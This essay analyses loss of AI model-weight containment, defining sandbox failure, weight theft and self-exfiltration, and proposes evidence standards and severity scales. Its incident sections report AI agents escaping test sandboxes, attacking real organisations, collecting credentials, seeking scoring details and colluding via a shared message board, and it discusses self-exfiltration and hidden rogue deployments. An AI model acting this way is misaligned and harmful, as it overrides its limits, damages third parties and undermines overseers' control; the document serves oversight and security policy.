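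A thief might repair a badly damaged copy of the weights through distillation, by training it on answers from the developer's service. The repaired model should count as a copy, because it began with stolen weights and the distillation only restored what compression or missing pieces had removed.

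## When a model acts outside its sandbox but its weights do not move

A model can do serious damage on other people's computers without its weights moving. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes OpenAI's models as having "escaped testing environments", and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic's had broken out of theirs. A reader could easily take either description to mean that the models' weights had got out.

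### Three events that sound alike

The models in these tests ran as agents, meaning that software let them issue commands, see the results and issue more. A sandbox is an isolated computer on which those commands run. The weights are usually on separate servers that run the model. If a sandbox has a route to the internet, the commands can reach a stranger's computer while the weights remain on the developer's servers. An agent that writes ten million tokens, at about four bytes each, produces 40 megabytes of text, or 0.002% of the size of a two-terabyte model.

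| Event | What crosses a boundary | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox failure: a model's actions reach outside systems | Commands, and any data they fetch | Stopping the model and cleaning up what it left behind |
| Outsiders reach the weights | Possibly a copy of the weights | Closing the access, if no copy left |
| Self-exfiltration: a model copies its own weights out | A copy of the weights | Finding and erasing every outside copy |

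Self-exfiltration requires much more than a sandbox failure. The agent needs a way to read the weight files, a connection that can transfer them and somewhere to store them. Running the copy also requires suitable hardware.

The definitions so far assume that a person does the copying, so they need small changes to cover self-exfiltration. A developer should give each agent its own permissions, as it would an employee. An agent that opens the weight files without permission then has unauthorised access, but the serving software that loads the weights to run the model does not. The possession-based definition refers to an unauthorised party holding a usable copy, but a copy on a rented server might have no human holder. The definition should therefore count any usable copy that a model puts outside the containment boundary, whether or not a person controls it.

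### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. A research model it never intended to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, did some of it. According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and 13 the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private test file. In its first disclosure, which it later updated, OpenAI (2026) also counted four accounts the agents had used on four other services.

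Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, through monitoring that uses language models to sort security alerts. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its research systems, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, which helped the companies connect their investigations.

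OpenAI's report uses the word "exfiltrated" several times to describe Hugging Face's code, credentials and data, not the model's weights. Some of that data moved towards the developer, ending up on OpenAI's own systems.

It is less clear whether any of OpenAI's weights moved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents also attacked the company's internal networks between July 13 and 19, and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. On July 19, according to the technical report, they read 956 secrets from a store of credentials and keys. OpenAI does not state whether the cluster held any weights, or whether any of the secrets could have given access to them.

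OpenAI had locked down the research model's weights by July 23, and six days later it found and shut down another snapshot from the same family. It moved these snapshots to restricted storage and began replacing their encryption keys. These precautions are sensible after such an intrusion and don't indicate that a copy of the weights left, but they also couldn't undo a copy made before July 23.

An outside investigation did not settle the question because it did not cover the extent of the security compromise or anything that happened on OpenAI's systems after July 13. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' conduct up to that date. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three found that about 1,200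 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had shared a message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

The writer Dwarkesh Patel pointed out this gap. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, he argued that the public evidence is consistent with the agents having copied out their own weights at some point after July 12. His claim is only that nobody has publicly ruled this out, and he offers no evidence that it happened.

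The agents' apparent motive makes self-exfiltration less likely. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, while OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions. Neither aim required a copy of the weights. But OpenAI also observed that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The original motive is therefore only weak evidence of what the agents did a week later.

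The timing doesn't show whether weights left the cluster either. The secrets were read on July 19, and an administrator account that an agent had created that day was deleted about ten hours later. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry about 4.6 terabytes in that time. Records of the traffic leaving the cluster would be far better evidence, and OpenAI may well have them, but its report gives no findings based on them.

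### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

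In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model took credentials from one of these systems, which belonged to a security company, and used them to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

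The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, identified all three the next day and notified the organisations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic is much clearer than OpenAI about the weights. It says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the incidents or deliberately try to escape its test environment. It also says the tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. Those systems presumably include its weight stores, and if so, the agents had no path to the weights. But this is the company's own account, and Anthropic had also believed that the machines had no internet access. When it published the post, it was discussing an outside review with METR, which could check whether the machines were isolated from both the internal systems and the internet.

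### What each definition would record

| Definition of loss | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: an agent without permission could have read the weights | Undetermined | No, if the test machines were as separate as Anthropic states |
| Unauthorised access: an agent read the weights | None reported | None reported |
| Possession: a usable copy ended up outside the boundary | None reported, but not publicly excluded | No, according to Anthropic |

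The table omits a definition based on control failure alone because its result depends on what the developer has declared as the containment boundary. Some developers might include the sandbox's network rules, since those rules also stand between an agent and the weight stores. The sandbox failure at OpenAI would then be a breach, and a control-failure definition would count it as a loss of weights even if no agent got near them. Under an exposure definition, OpenAI would have to establish what the administrator access and the 956 secrets could be used to access.

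The incident could also have involved other companies' weights, because Hugging Face stores private models for its customers. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents obtained working read access to one of Hugging Face's internal storage services. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that internal datasets and credentials had been accessed. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models, but was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data. Neither company has reported that an agent copied a private model. If an agent had copied one, the customer would have suffered a loss of containment caused by a model whose own weights had not moved.

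Even if no weights moved, these were serious security events. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and report the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed its largest planned run. The location of Claude's weights made no difference to the damage at the companies Claude broke into, but location did affect the response, because OpenAI and Anthropic could stop the activity by stopping their own tests.

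### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This term is about what a running system does and whether people can stop it, while loss of containment is about where the weights can be read.

By that definition, OpenAI did not lose control in July. Its responders began stopping the test runs less than six hours after the July 19 alert. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and treated loss of control as something still to come, writing that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Some people would use "loss of control" more loosely, for any period when agents act against the developer's wishes and nobody intervenes. That would cover much of the time from July 8, when the agents got onto the internet, to July 19. The stricter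 definition is more useful here because it distinguishes a developer that hasn't noticed a problem from one that can't stop it.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA was a loss of containment without a loss of control. Meta could no longer withdraw the model, but everyone who downloaded it could switch off their own copy, and the model did nothing unless somebody ran it. Someone who steals weights and runs them also controls the model, which is why the theft is dangerous.

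A developer can also lose control of a model while all its weights stay in place. Suppose agents with administrator access start extra copies of their model on the developer's own servers, hide them from the monitoring software and restart them whenever staff shut them down. Patel mentioned "persistent rogue internal deployments" of this kind as another possibility that the public evidence doesn't rule out. If the staff can't find or stop the copies, they have lost control of the model even though no copy has crossed the containment boundary. They can still cut the power to their own machines, which wouldn't stop copies running elsewhere if the weights had got out.

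Self-exfiltration can involve both loss of containment and loss of control. If a model copies its weights to a distant server and runs there without a human operator, the developer has lost containment and perhaps nobody has control. If the copy is only stored on a disk, containment has failed, but the copy isn't running, so nobody needs to control it.

### One reporting category or three

The case for a single category is that a developer often can't tell at first which kind of event it has. When the alert arrived on July 19, OpenAI knew only that accounts in its research systems were behaving unusually. The cause could have been a human thief looking for weights or an agent trying to pass a test. Staff linked the alert to the test later that day but did not connect it with Hugging Face until July 20. If the rules had required OpenAI to choose a category when the alert arrived, it might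 have chosen the wrong one.

The earlier warnings at OpenAI also support this view, because a broad category would have given each team somewhere to report what it had seen. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a shared message board and reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, the security team treated an outage the agents had caused as a compromise of one piece of software, and its leaders did not know how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI has since concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories, and is adding a procedure for misaligned models to its existing incident plan.

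Public monitoring already uses broad categories. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classifies Anthropic's case under a general scheme for AI incidents and hazards. That scheme works for a news database, but counting the entries would not show how often developers lose their weights.

Separate categories make it easier to decide what to do next. After a sandbox failure, the victims most need to know, because they have credentials to replace. Hugging Face needed that information within hours. When weights have left, there may be no particular victim to warn, and the developer has to destroy keys, look for copies and tell the authorities what the model could do if misused. After self-exfiltration, cloud companies may also need to search for a copy that is already running. An authority told only of an "AI containment incident" can't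 tell which of these responses is needed.

A single label can also lead people to close a case too early. Once a developer has stopped the agents and the victims have changed their passwords, the incident looks finished, and nobody has to determine whether the weights left. The public record of OpenAI's incident roughly fits this pattern, with 38 pages of technical detail but no finding on the weights.

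Whatever state law required of the two companies, a single duty to notify, with separate questions in the notice, would probably be better. The developer would state whether a model had acted on outside systems, whether any person or agent without permission could have read the weights, and whether a usable copy had left the boundary. The developer could answer "not yet determined" but would have to replace that answer later. On July 20, OpenAI could have reported that its models had probably reached Hugging Face and answered "not yet determined" to both questions about the weights. A week later, Anthropic could have reported that its models had reached three organisations and that no weights had left.

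## Judging whether a loss occurred from incomplete evidence

A developer that has answered "not yet determined" must eventually give a better answer. Investigators usually can't search the suspected thief's computers, so they have to work out from the developer's own records, and from any evidence found elsewhere, whether an unauthorised party got a usable copy of the weights.

### What investigators can examine

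Access logs can reveal a suspicious read, for example when an account that normally opens small configuration files reads two terabytes overnight. But they don't show whether anyone kept the data. An empty log is reassuring only if logging was on for that store and the entries were kept for the whole period. The public accounts of Microsoft's storage link don't establish that both conditions were met. Investigators also need to add up small reads, because an intruder could copy 2% of a weights file each day for 50 days.

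Key-use records help show whether a stolen file is readable. If an intruder copied an encrypted file and the developer can account for every release of the key, the copy is probably still unreadable. The records don't help once the key itself has left the developer's system, because the thief can then decrypt the file on another machine, where the developer can't record the key's use. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *COMSEC Access Briefing 2021* (2021) warns people who handle government keys about this kind of loss, saying that information lost through a weakened cryptographic system "may never be detected".

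The volume of outbound traffic can set an upper limit on how much data left over the network. If the smallest version of a model that still works is 400 gigabytes, and an independent meter shows only 40 gigabytes of unexplained outbound traffic during an intrusion, then no usable copy left by that route. Total traffic is much less informative, since a data centre that sends out eight terabytes a day, give or take 5%, could lose 400 gigabytes within its normal daily variation. The developer therefore has to know what the traffic was for. This is hard to establish for the model's own answers, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* derives mathematical limits on how much information even a capable attacker could send out in them. None of these methods would detect a drive that someone carries out of the building.

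A developer can also mark its copies by making slightly different changes to the weights it sends each partner. If a marked copy turns up outside the boundary, the developer knows that it has lost the weights and which copy leaked, but not whether the partner's employee or an intruder took it. Compression or further training might erase the mark, so the developer should test for this beforehand. A decoy, which is a file that looks like weights but that nobody has a reason to read, can give an earlier warning. Someone who opens it is probably looking for the real weights, though they may not have found them.

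If a leaked model turns up later, it is the strongest evidence, provided investigators can get the file. Two models trained separately do not end up with the same billions of numbers, so a close match with a secret model is practically proof of copying. If investigators can only put questions to the suspicious model, similar answers may come from distillation rather than copying. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six China-based companies of distillation.

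If a copy of the weights appears in public, it left on or before that date, possibly much earlier. The absence of a public copy is only weak evidence that nobody has one. LLaMA and Mistral's model surfaced because people wanted to share them, but an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

### How the US government judges lost keys

The US government has long had to make similar judgements about its cryptographic keys, because a spy can photograph a sheet of key material and put it back in the safe. It calls the protection of its communications, including the keys and equipment, communications security, or COMSEC. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a *COMSEC incident* as any occurrence that "potentially jeopardizes" the material or the communications it protects, and a *COMSEC insecurity* as an incident that officials have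 investigated and found to jeopardise them.

An Air Force instruction describes how officials get from one to the other. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Deviations* (2000), the evaluator chooses one of three findings:

- Compromise: the material is irretrievably lost, or the information clearly proves that an unauthorised person could get at it.
- Compromise cannot be ruled out: the material "could have been made available to an unauthorized person", but there is no clear proof.
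- No compromise: the information clearly proves that the material was not available to an unauthorised person.

Missing evidence can therefore never justify a finding of "no compromise". A unit with no records stays in the middle category, though a developer that says it has "no evidence" of theft may hope readers will conclude that none occurred.

The guidance for common cases is even stricter. Keys count as compromised if they are lost, if someone believes they destroyed them but has no paperwork to show it, or if they are recovered after a period when nobody can vouch for their handling. Unauthorised access also counts as compromise, but the instruction defines "access" as the capability and opportunity to learn the material in detail. Someone under escort, or kept from the details by physical controls, doesn't have access. For weights, access in this sense would be exposure.

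These strict rules work well for keys because a key is easy to replace, so wrongly assuming that one was compromised does little harm. A developer could adopt them unchanged for the keys that protect its weights. Applying them to the weights themselves would be harsher, because issuing a new model doesn't make the old one useless. A finding of compromise would often damage the developer's reputation and leave it with no remedy equivalent to replacing a key.

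The U.S. Air Force also separates deciding whether keys were compromised from deciding whether to replace them. An official who orders new keys as a precaution doesn't have to find later that the old ones were compromised, and a finding of compromise doesn't oblige anyone to replace them if that isn't feasible. The same rule would suit model weights well. OpenAI began replacing the encryption keys for some of its snapshots after the July intrusion, and a developer will take that step sooner if nobody can treat it as an admission of compromise.

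The unit's commander appoints a disinterested official to gather facts and recommend a finding, but the authority that controls the keys makes the decision. If that authority caused the incident, a higher office evaluates it. An AI developer, by contrast, would normally collect the evidence, judge it and suffer the consequences of an unfavourable finding. One possible solution is for the US government to place auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends. These auditors would have privileged access to security-relevant information, so they wouldn't have to rely on what the company chose to show them.

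### Four findings for weights

The middle category for keys covers both an open link with no logs and an intrusion in which several hundred gigabytes of unexplained traffic left a server that held weights. The second case is much more worrying, so splitting the category makes sense when adapting the scheme to weights. The resulting four findings are a proposal, not an existing standard.

| Finding | Evidence required | Example |
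|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Proof that an unauthorised party got a usable copy | The developer finds its secret weights on a stranger's server |
| Suspected | A specific sign that someone read or moved the weights without permission, but no proof of a usable copy | An intruder's account read the whole file, and the network records are missing |
| Cannot be ruled out | An unauthorised party could have read the weights, and the records don't settle whether anyone did | A public link to the weights worked for a week without logs |
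| Excluded | Records that would have revealed a usable copy leaving show that none left | An intruder had access for an hour, and independent meters on every exit recorded two gigabytes |

Each of these findings corresponds to a different definition of loss. Exposure alone supports a finding of "cannot be ruled out", unauthorised reading supports "suspected", and possession of a usable copy supports "confirmed". A developer and a regulator could still agree on what the evidence shows, even if they disagree about which of these events counts as "loss of containment". A control failure that gave nobody a way to reach the weights needs no finding.

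Two statements by Hugging Face about its July intrusion show the difference between "cannot be ruled out" and "excluded", although they concern tampering rather than loss. The company had analysed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the company had "no evidence" that anyone had modified public models, and it described its published software packages as "verified clean". The first statement is only as reliable as the search for evidence. The second reports that the packages passed a check, which comes closer to excluding tampering.

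In its statement about the unauthorised use of Mythos, Anthropic said it had "not detected" any breach beyond its vendor's environment, CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported in April. That is a reasonable thing to say early in an investigation, but the statement alone could not have supported a finding of "excluded" if the question had been whether someone had copied the weights.

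### The presumption in US health-data law

US health-data law sets a default for hospitals, insurers and their contractors that can't say what happened to patient information. eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, presumes a breach when someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses unsecured patient information in a way the privacy rules don't permit. The organisation can rebut the presumption only by demonstrating "a low probability that the protected health information has been compromised".

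The presumption replaced a "harm threshold" in the 2013 rule, which tests for the risk of compromise instead. Lisa Gallagher, a privacy specialist quoted by AAPC, an association for medical coders, explained that the change was made partly because harm to an individual is so subjective. The same change would help with weights, since nobody can say in the first week what a thief will eventually do with a model. This kind of rule already reaches beyond hospitals. The health department's explanation, *Breach Notification Rule*, notes that the Federal Trade Commission enforces similar provisions against vendors of personal health records.

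To show a low probability of compromise, the organisation must assess at least four factors, each of which has a counterpart for weights.

The first factor is the nature and extent of the information. A hospital considers which identifiers the records contain and how likely it is that someone could identify the patients. A developer would consider how complete and capable the exposed weights are, and how easily someone could obtain the missing parts, decrypt the file or repair the damage. An adapter for a public model would carry a high risk despite its small size, because the rest of the model is already available.

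The next part of the assessment is who received or used the information. A doctor at another hospital, who has a duty of confidentiality, poses less risk than an identity thief. Similarly, a security researcher who reports an open link to model weights is a far smaller worry than an extortion gang. But identifying the recipient can take time. Hugging Face learned that OpenAI was responsible for its intrusion the week after disclosing it, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Until the developer knows who the intruder was, it should assume the intruder was hostile.

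A hospital must also consider whether anyone acquired or viewed the data. Viewing matters little for weights, so the developer would ask whether an outsider read enough of the file to make a usable copy and had a way to take the copy out. The developer would use the access logs, key records and transfer volumes to judge this.

The remaining factor is how far the organisation has reduced the risk. If a thief has taken an encrypted file, destroying every copy of the key before the thief gets one is excellent mitigation. A written assurance that a copy has been deleted counts for something from a researcher but nothing from a criminal. Changing the passwords after a copy has left shouldn't count as mitigation.

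Adding up the four factors would sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose a researcher downloads an unreleased model through an open link, reports the problem the same day and deletes the file. Because the recipient is trustworthy and the mitigation is good, a hospital in a similar position might well conclude that there was a low probability of compromise. For weights, this should be a confirmed loss of low severity, because a usable copy left the boundary. The recipient's identity and the mitigation mostly affect how serious a loss is, while the other two factors help establish whether there was one.

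The health rule also has three exclusions. Two cover honest mistakes by staff, such as an employee opening the wrong record. The third applies when the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient "would not reasonably have been able to retain such information". For weights, this exclusion would cover an outsider who could take away only a few megabytes. A developer should have to support that belief with measurements, which are much easier to obtain for a huge file than for a glimpse of a patient's chart.

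### How much an alarm should change the finding

The health rule gives no figure for a "low probability". Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that probability depends on the quality of the records. The example uses invented figures.

Suppose an intruder has reached a developer's network, and investigators initially put the chance that the intruder copied the weights at 2%. The developer has an alarm that detects 80% of copying. It also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it goes off in 5% of intrusions in which nobody copies the weights. If the alarm goes off, the probability of copying becomes:

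(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 25%

It may be easier to picture 1,000 such intrusions, of which 20 involve copying.

| | Weights copied | Weights not copied | Chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 16 in 65, about 25% |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 4 in 935, about 0.4% |

When the alarm goes off, the chance that the weights were copied rises from 2% to about 12 times that, but three out of four alarms are still false. This is enough for a finding of "suspected", which doesn't mean "probable". If the alarm doesn't go off, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

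Silence from a weaker alarm is much less reassuring. If the alarm detects only 30% of copying, it misses 14 of the 20 thefts, and silence lowers the chance of theft only to about 1.5% (14 in 945). The developer can truthfully say "our monitoring found nothing" in both cases, but the statement is much stronger evidence against theft in the first.

Measured detection rates can vary even more widely. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm designed to keep the overall chance of a false alarm to 1%. It caught anywhere from none to all of the simulated thefts, depending on the model and the attack.

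An alarm is also useless if staff ignore it. Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. If a developer's staff follow up only half of its alarms, chosen more or less at random, an 80% detection rate is effectively 40%. If there was no follow-up, the chance that the weights were copied is then about 1.2%. Investigators should therefore review the alerts that staff dismissed as well as those they escalated.

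The starting figure matters at least as much as the alarm. A figure of 2% might suit an intruder who reached an office network, but not one who had administrator access to the weight store for a week. If investigators start at 30%, the chance is still about 8% when the better alarm stays silent. There are few confirmed thefts to base a starting figure on, so a developer should show its result for several figures, because otherwise it could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing a convenient one.

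Different kinds of evidence can reinforce each other. If a second, independent alarm is as reliable as the first and both go off, the probability of a loss rises from 2% to about 84%. But two alarms that read the same log are not independent, and an intruder who deletes that log stops both from going off. The absence of a leaked copy is only weak evidence that no loss occurred. If one thief in ten publishes the weights within a year, a year without a leak lowers the probability only from 2% to 1.8%.

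Whether 0.4% is enough to clear the developer depends on the standard. It would probably count as a low probability under the health rule, but the Air Force's "no compromise" requires clear proof, and four thefts in a thousand intrusions would go unnoticed. One option is to let the developer close the investigation once the probability of loss falls to an agreed low level, but leave the finding at "cannot be ruled out". "Excluded" would then keep its strict meaning, and the developer would have to reopen the case if a copy turned up.

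### Should the law presume a loss?

The main argument for a presumption is that it stops developers from benefiting from poor logging. Suppose one developer has the 80% alarm and another has no logs or alarms, and both suffer 1,000 intrusions like those in the example. If they must report only when they have evidence of copying, the careful developer reports 65 cases and the careless one reports none, although each has lost its weights 20 times. A presumption reverses this, because the careful developer can rebut it in 935 cases, if a 0.4% chance of copying counts as low, while the careless developer can't rebut it in any.

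However, a presumption applies only to intrusions and exposures that the developer knows about, so a company that never looks for open links will have nothing to explain. Microsoft learned about its storage link from an outside firm. Regulators would still need audits to find developers that choose not to look.

The main objection is that 980 of the careless developer's 1,000 notices concern intrusions in which nobody took the weights, so an authority could easily miss the other 20. In practice there should be far fewer notices, because few companies hold frontier weights and the presumption would apply only when an outsider had a complete path to them. Even so, a regulator needs ways to deal with weak cases with little effort.

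Military practice offers several ways to simplify incident handling. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) lets a unit combine incidents of the same category found in a single inspection into one report. The Air Force has units handle some minor lapses locally, such as clerical errors in records when the unit has kept full control of the material. A US defence checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2026), encourages early resolution at the lowest appropriate level once investigators have ruled out compromise and any harm to national security. An AI developer could similarly send one notice covering 30 servers that shared the same faulty setting.

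A presumption can also harm a company that lost nothing. Customers and investors may take "presumed loss" to mean "loss", and the company may be unable to prove otherwise through no fault of its own, for example because a skilled intruder deleted its logs. This is a serious objection and a good reason for the presumption to lead to "cannot be ruled out" and never directly to "confirmed".

The usual reply is that a finding can be provisional. The Air Force's form for a first report asks for an initial assessment in the same three terms, and evaluators may reach a milder finding if later reports describe mitigating circumstances. The U.S. Navy requires an "amplifying report" whenever someone discovers significant new information, and an inquiry in progress does not excuse a late first report. A developer could likewise report "suspected" and withdraw that finding a few days later, once network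 records showed that the unexplained traffic was a backup.

This reply is only partly convincing. Military reports go to a restricted group of officials, and the Air Force's sample first reports are marked "confidential", so withdrawing one does the unit little harm. A public retraction may never reach everyone who read the accusation. The authority should therefore keep provisional findings confidential where it safely can, although partners who hold the same weights may need to know at once.

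Provisional findings help only when better evidence is expected. If a developer is still collecting records from its cloud provider, a few more days may be enough to determine whether a loss occurred. If nobody kept the relevant logs, the finding may have to remain "cannot be ruled out" indefinitely.

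## Setting severity levels

A developer needs to assign a severity level alongside a finding such as "suspected", because the finding describes only how sure the developer is that it lost the weights. A confirmed leak of an obsolete model may do little harm, while a suspected theft of a model that can attack power grids may justify calling the government immediately. Other industries set severity levels by the quantity that escaped, by consequences and weakened defences, or by several measured effects.

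### Thresholds by quantity

The API's *Recommended Practice 754*, which supplies the refinery definition of loss of containment, has four tiers. Tier 1 covers losses of containment with the greatest consequences, and Tier 2 covers those with lesser ones. The API describes a typical Tier 3 event as a challenge to the plant's barriers that stopped short of Tier 1 or Tier 2 consequences. Tier 4 measures how well parts of the management system perform. Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use.

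When material escapes without catching fire, the tier usually depends on how much got out within any one hour. These are some of the minimum amounts in the American Petroleum Institute's reporting guide:

| Material | Tier 1 outdoors | Tier 1 indoors | Tier 2 outdoors | Tier 2 indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic class when inhaled | 5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.25 kg |
| Flammable gas | 500 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 25 kg |
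| Liquid whose vapour first ignites at 23–60 °C | 2,000 kg | 200 kg | 200 kg | 100 kg |

The outdoor Tier 1 threshold is 400 times higher for the liquid than for the most toxic materials, so the company has to know what escaped before it can judge severity from the quantity. The indoor thresholds are lower because people are closer to the release and have fewer ways out.

Some consequences put a release in a tier regardless of its size. A death, an officially declared evacuation of the neighbourhood, or at least $100,000 of fire damage makes it Tier 1. Fire damage of $2,500 is enough for Tier 2.

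### Thresholds by consequence and weakened defences

The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) defines seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". A single death from radiation is Level 4, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is Level 5, and Chernobyl is Level 7.

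Assessors rate an event separately for its effect on people and the environment, on the barriers inside a facility, and on "defence in depth", the layers of protection that prevent accidents. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level. An event that weakened the defences but had no actual consequences can't be rated above Level 3. It can reach Level 3 only if the failure of every layer could have caused an accident of Level 5 or worse. Assessors can also add one level for aggravating factors such as poor procedures or a poor safety culture.

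For large accidents, INES does use quantity. Assessors convert the radioactive material released into an equivalent amount of one isotope, iodine-131. The IAEA prefers this to measuring the doses people received because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a serious accident. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, since a serious theft is still serious if the thief is slow to use them. But nobody has a way to convert every model into units of one standard model.

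The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) covers the loss or theft of radioactive sources, but the IAEA doesn't intend it for rating security events or malicious acts. It is therefore more useful for deciding how to structure a severity scale than for judging how serious a theft is based on who stole the weights.

### Thresholds by several measured effects

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, requires banks and other financial firms to report "major" incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds, which include the following:

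| Effect | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients | More than 10% of those using the service, or more than 100,000 |
| Transactions | More than 10% of the daily average, by number or value |
| Duration | Longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for critical functions |
| Geography | Impact in at least two EU member states |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |
| Reputation | Media coverage, for example, or repeated complaints from different clients |

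An incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds. Malicious, unauthorised access to a firm's systems is enough by itself if it may lead to data losses. The European Commission explains that such intrusions can have serious consequences even when nobody yet knows their impact.

DORA also requires a firm to treat repeated small incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent cause and together meet the test. This rule would be useful for weights, because several brief exposures caused by the same faulty setting may matter more than any one of them.

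A theft of weights would not meet most of the other thresholds, because the developer's service keeps running and no customer loses access. The rule on malicious access would cover an intruder but might not cover someone like the customer's employee who leaked Mistral's model, apparently out of enthusiasm.

### Why quantity works badly for weights

If a developer borrowed the refinery method and put every loss of at least one terabyte in the top tier, that tier would include the loss of an obsolete two-terabyte model but exclude the loss of a working half-terabyte copy of the developer's most dangerous model.

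Measuring the flow per hour would be worse. A slow leak of gas may disperse harmlessly, but an intruder who copies the weights slowly still gets the whole file. At ten megabits per second, the intruder takes out only 4.5 gigabytes an hour, so a threshold of 100 gigabytes in any one hour would never be reached.

The refinery method's order of questions is the part worth keeping. A plant classifies the material before it considers the amount. For weights, the developer should establish what the model can do and whether the copy works before asking how many people have it.

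### What makes a loss serious

The most important factor is how much dangerous capability the copy adds to what its holder could already do. A model that writes convincing phishing emails adds little if anyone can download another that does the same, but one that finds unknown flaws in hospital software adds a great deal if no published model can do so. Developers often test for such abilities before release, so they should have a rating on file before any theft.

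The model's capability matters only once the holder can run the copy. Until then, the danger depends on whether they can get the decryption key or the missing parts.

Who holds the weights affects both the likelihood and the scale of misuse. A criminal group may want to extort money or sell access, while a state agency may have the hardware and patience to get more out of the model than its developer did.

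How widely the weights have spread is the closest useful equivalent to quantity. The important difference is between a few holders, whom investigators might find, and a public copy that anyone can download. Going from one holder to two is also serious, because the second may have very different plans for the weights.

The chance of recovering the weights depends heavily, but not entirely, on how widely they have spread. Recovering them from one holder in a country that won't cooperate may be as hard as recovering them from a thousand strangers.

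An intruder may also have altered the original weights. This isn't a loss of containment, but leaving it out of the rating could make a serious event look trivial. If an intruder steals a useless encrypted file and plants a hidden instruction in the model that customers use, the alteration is more serious than the theft. The developer could rate the alteration separately and report the higher of the two levels, as INES does with its three areas. On a four-level scale, an altered model that nobody used might be Level 1, and one that served customers might be Level 3.

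### A framework tested on ten incidents

One AI-specific proposal treats any theft of weights as an emergency. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor applies eight criteria in order:

1. Causation: was AI a causal factor?
2. Scope: does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
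3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did weights leave, or did the developer lose control?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they belong together?
5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Spread across borders: does containing the incident require international coordination?
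7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
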